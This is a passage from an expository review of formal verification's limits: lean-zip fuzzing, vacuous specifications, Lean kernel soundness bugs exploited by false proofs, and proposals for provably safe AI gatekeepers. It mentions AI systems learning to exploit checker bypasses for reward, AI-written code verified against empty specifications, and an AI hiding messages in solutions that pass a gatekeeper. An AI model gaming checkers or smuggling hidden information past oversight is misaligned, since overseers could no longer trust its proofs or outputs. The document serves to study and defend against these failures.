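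The model of the machine also leaves out programs with several threads, libraries that the system links when a program starts, and faulty hardware. The verified programs use musl, a small version of the standard C library. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes the researchers as saying that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a larger C library. Most users therefore run different machine code from the code in the proofs. A bug in the library's source would usually affect both versions, so the proofs are still evidence about the users' version, but they do not guarantee its safety.

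Leip describes an effort by the security companies Zellic and V12 to close part of this gap with a Lean model of x86 programs under Linux. Before a simple C program reaches its main function, glibc on x86 tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. For example, musl's string comparison function takes 14 instructions, while the version that glibc selects for the chosen processor takes 316, with 45 jumps.

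Their first published theorem covers runs of one program from when Linux starts it until it exits. Every run that reaches the main function ends in a specified way. The theorem allows a run to crash earlier, during glibc's start-up, but limits what the program may do in that case. It assumes one specific processor and a kernel that never refuses requests for memory, and it still covers only single-threaded programs with all their libraries built in.

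### A proved compression library under attack

In early 2026 a general-purpose AI model with no special training in theorem proving rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved the new version correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented this library, lean-zip, as a result that nobody had expected to be possible yet. Leonardo de Moura is Lean's chief architect. One of the main theorems concerns a round trip:

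decompress(compress(data, level)) = data,

for every compression level and every byte array with fewer than 1,024³ bytes, or one gibibyte.

The round-trip theorem assumes the size limit, so it does not apply to larger files. It also does not show that the output is smaller than the input, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy the same equation. Other theorems about lean-zip cover parts of the compression method itself. The round-trip theorem covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, but an attacker can construct a file that no compressor would produce.

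In April, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tested lean-zip with such files. All theorems and documentation were first removed so that Claude would not know that the code was verified and give up early. Claude then attacked the code with 16 fuzzers, which ran for about 19 hours and 105,823,818 executions, and with several other tools for finding memory errors.

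It found no memory errors in the verified code. This is largely due to Lean's type system, which rules out many memory errors in ordinary Lean code, whether or not anyone has proved theorems about it. The round-trip theorem does not explain the result because it does not cover malformed input.

Claude found two faults outside the verified code, and both involve the ZIP archive field that records a compressed file's size. Nobody had proved any theorems about the archive parser, which passes this number on without comparing it with the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive can therefore make the program request several exabytes of memory and crash.

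The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes and computed this sum in 64-bit arithmetic. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes and tried to read up to n bytes into them, which could overwrite neighbouring memory. The bug affected every version of Lean at the time.

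The faults in the parser and the runtime need different remedies. Somebody could prove the parser safe in Lean, like the rest of the library. Another theorem about lean-zip would not have helped with the runtime fault, because proofs about Lean code assume that the runtime is correct. Verifying the final machine code would cover the runtime too, which is an advantage of Anthropic and Zellic's approach.

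### Specifications that require too little

A verifier accepts any program that meets its specification, even if the specification requires almost nothing. The claim that a program meets its specification is usually written {P} C {Q}, which means that if the precondition P holds and the program C finishes, then the postcondition Q holds of the result. *VerusEval* (2026) points out that every program meets the specification if P is never true or Q is always true.

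The specification "whenever the guard opens, the arm stops" is true of the four-state robot arm, but only because the guard never opens. Such a claim is called vacuous. The term comes from model checking, and *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the idea to work by Beer and colleagues in 2001. Commercial model checkers now routinely test for vacuity.

Contradictory hypotheses can be hard to notice. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an AI-written Lean version of a published result about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. The statement had passed a check because its translation back into ordinary language seemed faithful, but its hypotheses contradicted each other, so any conclusion would follow from them. The project now replaces the conclusion of each theorem with a meaningless symbol and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion,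 and the hypotheses are probably contradictory.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often AI-written programs count as verified without a proof that they do their job. They distinguish three "failure surfaces", each with its own question:

- Surface A, verifier acceptance: does the verifier accept the proof?
- Surface B, specification binding: does the proved statement refer to the specification?
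- Surface C, semantic fidelity: does the specification capture what the user wanted?

One of their examples is a program that should return the largest number in a list. Suppose the specification defines a condition MaxCorrect, but the program has no postcondition. Dafny still checks properties such as termination, and it accepts the program, which passes A but fails B. Now suppose the postcondition does mention MaxCorrect, but MaxCorrect only requires the result to be at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 then passes A and B but fails C.

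The test for Surface B is a syntactic check that takes less than 10 milliseconds. A program passes if at least one of its postconditions names a condition or function from the specification file.

Vempaty and colleagues applied the check to a method that Li and colleagues published in 2025, in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and software then translates it into Python. Vempaty's team reproduced it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems, with ten attempts per problem.

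| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 164 | 228 | 1,055 |
| Attempts that Dafny accepted (%) | 99.1 | 97.2 | 92.2 |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition (%) | 5.3 | 9.6 | 10.9 |
| Accepted programs that pass the Surface B check (%) | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The prompt probably explains much of this. Its example program has no postcondition and instead lists test cases with their expected results, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Most of the programs were right, but the evidence for this is that 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed that benchmark's basic tests, not that Dafny accepted them.

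The last row of the table understates how many programs have a meaningful proof. A postcondition such as "the result equals 2x" fails the check because it doesn't use any name from the specification file. The check also passes a postcondition that is always true, as long as it uses such a name. The row above is stronger evidence, because a program without any postcondition has no proof that its output is right. All these results come from one model.

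For Surface C, Vempaty and colleagues tested their own system, VCG, which releases a component as verified only if it passes the Surface B check. They used two sets of Rust problems, again with ten attempts per problem. On the first set, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts produced a fully verified program, and 124 of those programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On the second, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts produced one, and 229 of those programs (14.8%) failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also explain some failures.

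A program could also pass the tests with a poor specification. Vempaty and colleagues examined the 1,316 verified programs in the second set that had passed. One of their checks turned the postcondition into a program and tested whether it accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 (41%) passed this and three related checks.

These checks can reveal a bad specification but cannot prove that one is right. Lahiri (2024) explains in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that no algorithm can guarantee that a formal specification matches the user's intent, because that intent is informal. As proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification takes up a larger share of the effort. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this point in *The proof is in the spec*, where they discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to formalise a software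 development kit in Lean. This led to 16 sets of bug fixes. But the proofs were about Claude's Lean model of the code, and an error in that model could hide a real bug or suggest one that does not exist.

### Faults in Lean itself

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel, the program that checks every proof, accepted the disproof because of a bug. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which every statement follows. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

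De Moura describes the bug as an implementation error, not a flaw in Lean's logic, in an account that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel converts certain complicated type definitions into simpler ones before checking them. If a definition had a parameter that its data never used, the conversion dropped the expression in that position before the kernel had checked it, so an expression that broke Lean's typing rules could go undetected.

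Nobody would trigger this bug by accident, because the part of Lean that reads ordinary source files catches the faulty expression. An attacker has to bypass that check with a metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean processes a file. But an AI system rewarded for any proof the kernel accepts may learn to look for such bypasses.

The Lean team recommends a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may be dishonest. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could be exploited even with comparator. It was the second kernel bug in a week. Patrick Hulin had found the first with the help of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) states that comparator was not vulnerable to that one.

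An independent checker gives further protection. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda, a checker for Lean, in a different programming language, and it checked the expression that the kernel ignored. An old version of nanoda still accepted the Collatz proof because it had a separate bug, which the expression had also been written to exploit. Developers had fixed that bug a week before Gopinathan's report, so the current version would have rejected the proof. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design.

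Two checkers are therefore much safer than one if different people designed them and users keep both up to date. A false proof can still pass both, and AI is making it easier to find pairs of bugs that allow this. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the public report about nanoda. After a checker is fixed, people can run it on old proofs, which takes far less work than finding the proofs again.

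In September the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that exploited another kind of fault. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces the fault to a Lean function that extracts part of a string, not to the kernel. When the requested part starts at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. One can therefore prove both that the result is empty and that it is not.

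The contradiction requires native_decide, a command that proves a statement by running compiled code. The command adds the compiler to the trusted base, and Lean records this as an extra axiom, which is visible to anyone who lists the axioms behind the false proof. The Lean team fixed the memory-safety part of the problem within about three hours and the disagreement between the two versions within five days. TorchLean's use of fast floating-point arithmetic carries a similar risk.

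### When the formal proof differs from the written one

If the checker is right and the formal statement is the intended one, the theorem is proved, but the written proof published alongside the formal one may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, using the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model silently corrected the factorisation to (x − 1)²(x + 1) and returned a valid Lean proof of the claim.

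The main case that Bastounis and colleagues examine is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues dispute that the Lean code faithfully translates the paper, and they document two differences. They accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

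One difference concerns an estimate in Lemma 8.6. To bound the first m derivatives of a solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the corresponding Lean theorem uses m + 5. The Lean version is weaker because it needs one more derivative of the input. The other difference concerns a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean bound contains an extra quantity absent from the paper's bound, and the Lean proof uses a different argument.

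These differences do not weaken the formal theorem, because the Lean proof uses its own versions of the lemmas throughout. They matter to anyone who wants to reuse the paper's sharper estimate or learn from its argument, since Lean has not checked either. Bastounis and colleagues rightly conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other. It remains unclear how many more differences exist and whether any of them involves an error. When the team asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the texts, it found each of the two documented differences in little more than three minutes, which suggests that AI could also help find the rest.

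### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also claim that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument starts from a list of all polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on with integer coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, x₉. A textbook author picks a number e and makes two definitions:

- n_e is the least natural number n for which p_e(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x₉.
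- r_e = 1/(n_e + 1).

The author then remarks that (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1, which is elementary algebra. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then n_e does not exist and the remark refers to nothing. According to Bastounis and colleagues, a faithful translator must then refuse to translate it.

They prove that no algorithm can decide for every e whether n_e exists, even with access to an oracle that solves the halting problem. A polynomial equation can encode whether a given program halts on input n. For such polynomials, n_e exists exactly if the program runs forever on at least one input. The oracle can decide whether the program halts on any single n, but there are infinitely many n to check. Definitions with more alternations of "for all" and "there is" make the problem harder still, without limit.

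The theorem is correct, but it does not show that translation is this hard. A translator could write, "There is a least n for which the equation has no solution, and the number r = 1/(n + 1) satisfies the identity." This is a meaningful Lean statement for every e, and the translator can write it without knowing whether n exists. If n does not exist, the statement is false and has no proof. The hard part is deciding whether a mathematical claim is true, which nobody expects an algorithm to do for every claim. A careful author would prove that n exists before using it, so a translator could translate that proof or report that it is missing.

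The result also applies only to a translator that must always either translate or refuse. A translator that sometimes returns "I don't know" avoids undecidability, just as a gatekeeper can by refusing some safe programs.

The example does show that, in practice, an AI system that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it can easily end up with a faulty one. Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so there is no least n without a solution. A translation that uses Lean's function still sets n_e = 0 and r_e = 1, and Lean accepts it.

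Such errors have occurred on a large scale. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checks that the translations were faithful. Meta reported that 56% of the statements in one book had been formalised. Bastounis and colleagues quote the Lean user Jack McCarthy, who looked at that book and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error.

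### Questions to ask about a Lean proof

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, proposes questions to ask before believing such a claim. One is whether the code compiles. This is easy to check for most projects, but for Fermat's Last Theorem the blogger ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine from Anthropic with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

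The post opens with the question of whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily be misled.

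An expert can often check a short statement by reading it. The post gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but a correct checker would reject any proof of it.

Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list, and argues that the best evidence for the definitions is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem from them. This is good evidence that no definition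 mistakenly leaves out a group that belongs on the list, because that error would make the theorem false and the proof would fail. But the proof could still succeed if a definition let in extra groups, because every finite simple group would still be on the list.

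## Proposals to build provably safe AI

Some researchers want to use proofs to control what powerful AI systems can do. Two proposals, from 2023 and 2024, would let such a system act only after a program has checked a proof that the action is acceptable. People would not have to understand the AI system or read the proof, but they would have to describe the relevant part of the world in a formal language. The proof would cover only what is in that description.

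### Hardware that refuses unproved code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to extend proof-carrying code to all powerful computers and dangerous machines. They add three kinds of device:

- Provably compliant hardware meets a formal specification. An example is a graphics processor that runs only code with a valid proof.
- A provable contract is secure hardware that checks a formal rule before it allows a physical action, such as a drone's take-off.
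- A provable meta-contract controls how people may create or change other contracts, for example by a vote.

In this plan, a neural network first learns a task through ordinary machine learning, and AI then turns what the network has learned into conventional code with a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because the main strength of neural networks is learning, and other kinds of program can run just as efficiently. AI may write the code and the proof, but people keep control of the specification and the proof checker, which can be as short as one existing checker's 300 lines of Python.

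Such hardware could also enforce limits that are easy to specify. A processor might need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, so that whoever issues them could stop it. It might stop working after a certain date or outside a certain area. If its sensors detected tampering, it would erase its keys. Tegmark and Omohundro list a formal model of tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

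Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of methods, of which the 2023 proposal is one. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 authors, and so is Joseph Halpern, who co-wrote the 1991 manifesto for model checking. An AI system is "guaranteed safe" in their sense if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- The world model describes mathematically what would happen as a result of the AI's output. It should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects.
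- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Ideally, a society would settle this by public deliberation.
- The verifier shows that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The result may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computation.

They rank the options for each component by how much safety each would give if it worked, whether or not anyone can build it yet.

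| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in all possible worlds |
| Specification | 0: none | 4: a logical formula that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
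| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: an automated search for failures that uses the system's internal states | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can measure how much of the system's state space a finite search has left uncovered. A high level for one component does not make up for a low level in another. If the world model is a trained black-box simulator (level 1), even a level 10 proof shows only how the AI would behave in the simulator.

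### What the proof is about

In both proposals, the checker confirms that Γ ⊢ Safe, where Γ contains the axioms about the machine and its surroundings. As with the robot arm, the proof applies to the real machine only if those axioms are true.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a proof is necessary for safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every statement that is true in all models has a proof. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that a safety property without a proof must have a violation, which a powerful hostile AI may find.

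This is right for a finite machine that Γ describes completely, but not for a machine in a partly described world. If the finite machine is safe, a search through all its states proves it, although the search may be far too long to carry out. In a partly described world, the absence of a proof shows only that the property fails in some model of Γ, and that model may not match the real world. For example, if Γ contains nothing about whether a certain molecule is poisonous, no proof from Γ can show that it is harmless, even if it is.

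Critics have objected that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They also want the guarantee to reflect doubts about the model. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The system then meets its specification in the real world with a probability of at least

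(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a thousand, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000 steps. The proof does not supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it from data. An estimate from normal operation may be much too low if an adversary looks for situations where the model fails.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Both papers use DNA synthesis as an example. Tegmark and Omohundro consider a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus and hires a laboratory to make its DNA. In their provably safe world, synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety.

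An order is a string x of the letters A, C, G and T. The safety claim has two parts:

1. For every x, if the machine makes x, then x is allowed.
2. For every x, if x is allowed, then x is not harmful.

The claim that the machine makes nothing harmful follows from two parts. Part 1 is that the machine fills only allowed orders, and part 2 is that no allowed order produces anything harmful. "Allowed" can be defined by a rule about the text of the order, which a program can check. Proving part 1 requires a formal description of the machine's software and hardware, including the assumption that nobody can bypass the check. Part 2 is a claim about biology, so no analysis of the machine can establish it. Even stating it requires a definition of "harmful" that specifies who might suffer, from what dose, and whether the definition covers products that customers make by combining several orders.

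The sources contain four versions of the rule, which divide the work differently.

| Version | What a program checks | What somebody must establish about biology |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted sequences | The order is on the list | Every sequence on the list is safe |
| List of forbidden pathogens | The order matches none of them | The list and the matching rule cover every dangerous sequence |
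| Cell-entry test | In a simulation, no protein that the sequence encodes lets a virus enter human cells | The simulation misses no real route, and nothing that fails to enter is harmful |
| Risk limit | A proof that the risk in the world model is below a limit | The world model does not underestimate the risk |

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, took the 2023 paper to require a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, and estimated that this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists do not know what all the DNA in the human body does. Omohundro replied, in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), that the proposal had always been for a biosafety board, not an automated system, to draw up a list of permitted sequences. The proof would show only that no AI system can make the machine depart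 from that list.

A permitted list makes the proof feasible because part 2 becomes the board's responsibility. But it provides a weaker guarantee than the 2023 paper proposed, in which AI systems for biochemical design would produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans". It also restricts research. There are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ possible sequences of 300 letters, so a list will leave out almost everything a scientist might invent.

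Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably cannot make "certain pathogens" (the second row of the table). If the guarantee covers only those pathogens, it requires little biology beyond a rule for recognising their variants. Their more ambitious example, the risk limit, requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, and its specification also covers toxic chemicals.

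The cell-entry test comes from Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper. To show that a virus cannot infect people, a program would pair each protein that the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and simulate whether the pair would let the virus in. For 10 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, this would take 30,000 small simulations instead of one simulation of a whole body. The test is deliberately cautious and would also reject some useful gene therapies. Its guarantee depends on the simulations, and would be false if they missed even one route into a cell. The test also does not cover toxins that harm people without infecting them. Ammann presents the idea as an illustration and accepts that it is beyond current capabilities.

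### Objections that cheaper proofs have weakened

Verifying even a small operating system used to take experts an enormous amount of work. Andrew Dickson criticised both proposals in 2024, doubting that AI would make the whole process easier soon enough to matter. Ammann replied in 2025 that success rates on one theorem-proving benchmark had risen from 26% to 63% within a year. Later that year, Tegmark reported in *Provably Safe AI* a rise from 68% to 96% in automatic program verification, also within a year, and described work on a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal. Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries have since shown that AI can verify existing software on a large scale.

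The effort of producing proofs is therefore a much weaker objection than it was. But it was only part of the argument made by Dickson, who had accepted that AI would probably help with proving and considered modelling and specification harder.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, objects that nobody can usefully verify a model with billions of parameters. Ammann replies that the 2024 proposal does not require this, because a gatekeeper accepts each of the AI's solutions only if it comes with a valid proof that the solution meets the specification. This reply has become stronger as AI systems have learned to supply such proofs, at least for software.

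An AI could hide a message or a side effect in a solution that passes the gatekeeper's check. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that no other solution meets the specification. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 solutions were acceptable, the choice among them could convey ten bits. Many practical problems have more than one good solution, so Ammann would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can convey.

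### Objections that proofs cannot answer

Dickson mainly objects that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, so proofs can cover only a simplified and uncertain model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the best theories of physics completely accurate in certain domains. But they concede in a footnote that physics alone is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

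Omohundro replies that engineers can design systems so that safety can be proved, without having to predict everything, much as chip designers follow rules that give strong guarantees about how a chip will behave. The same argument answered the claim that undecidability makes verification impossible. It works well for locks, processors and the control software of a synthesis machine, because a manufacturer can reject any design that is too hard to analyse. It does not help with part 2 of the DNA example, because nobody designed the human body to be easy to verify.

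Ammann argues that a world model has to be accurate but not exact. The statement that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. Ammann cites a table-tennis robot whose designers trained it in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot beats most human players, which shows that a rough model can be useful, but the model has no certified error bound, so it has not been proved sound.

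In a comment on the response, Hatfield-Dodds dismisses the idea that sound over-approximations can be tight enough to be useful, calls the agenda "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Jeannin and colleagues' safe regions for aircraft advisories are a partial answer, but they use a much simplified model of an encounter, and there is no comparable result for a living organism.

Dickson also points out that predictions need detailed data about the initial state. According to Ammann, a model needs such data to predict a single future, but not to allow for a range of possibilities. For example, the braking car needed 40 metres to stop when its speed and deceleration were known exactly. If the speed may be anywhere from 19 to 21 m/s and the deceleration anywhere from 3 to 5 m/s², a controller that allows 73.5 metres is still safe. The missing data make the controller more cautious without invalidating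 the proof. But the true values must be known to lie within those ranges, and nobody knows such ranges for most of the quantities that determine how a new virus affects a body.

As a further safeguard, Ammann proposes a runtime monitor, similar in purpose to ModelPlex, that can switch to a simple backup controller. The verifier then has to show only that the backup could still recover the system over the next few steps. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor tests the model. Hatfield-Dodds, who considers monitoring an excellent idea, is therefore wrong to object that a real guarantee would make it pointless. A more serious limit is that monitoring works only if there is a safe state to return to, as when a car can stop, and there is none once a virus has been released.

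Dickson also asks how buyers can know that the machine they received is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests combining cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware. A digital signature can show that a file has not changed since somebody signed it, but not that the transistors match the design, so buyers still have to trust the manufacturer or inspect the chip.

The last dispute is about scope. Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood domains such as electrical grids and supply chains, but does not consider it promising for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates use closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI to argue that it is important. This objection is fair for the 2023 paper, whose subtitle calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI". Ammann makes the narrower claim that verified infrastructure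 would limit the damage a hostile AI or its users could do, even if the AI itself remained unverified.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to put the 2024 proposal into practice through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine research teams joined the part of the programme devoted to applications.

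In late 2025 ARIA cancelled a planned strand to develop specialised AI systems for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. It later dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application, while letting existing projects finish. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

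The programme's revised thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, appeared in May 2026 and adds that the change was made partly because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA does not attribute the change to the difficulty of modelling the physical world, but the programme now concentrates on systems whose behaviour is easier to define. A processor, for example, has a documented instruction set, unlike a human body. Ammann also expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. One part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to examine these, such as software that looks for edge cases and hidden assumptions.

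According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million by early December 2026. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA was still building and testing an open-source toolkit that includes a common language for different kinds of model and a database that can require a proof before it accepts a new entry.

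The most concrete result ARIA describes comes from the earlier work on applications, in which a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses for AI. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI systems for these uses. ARIA does not yet report an AI system in regular use that has the kind of guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues defined.
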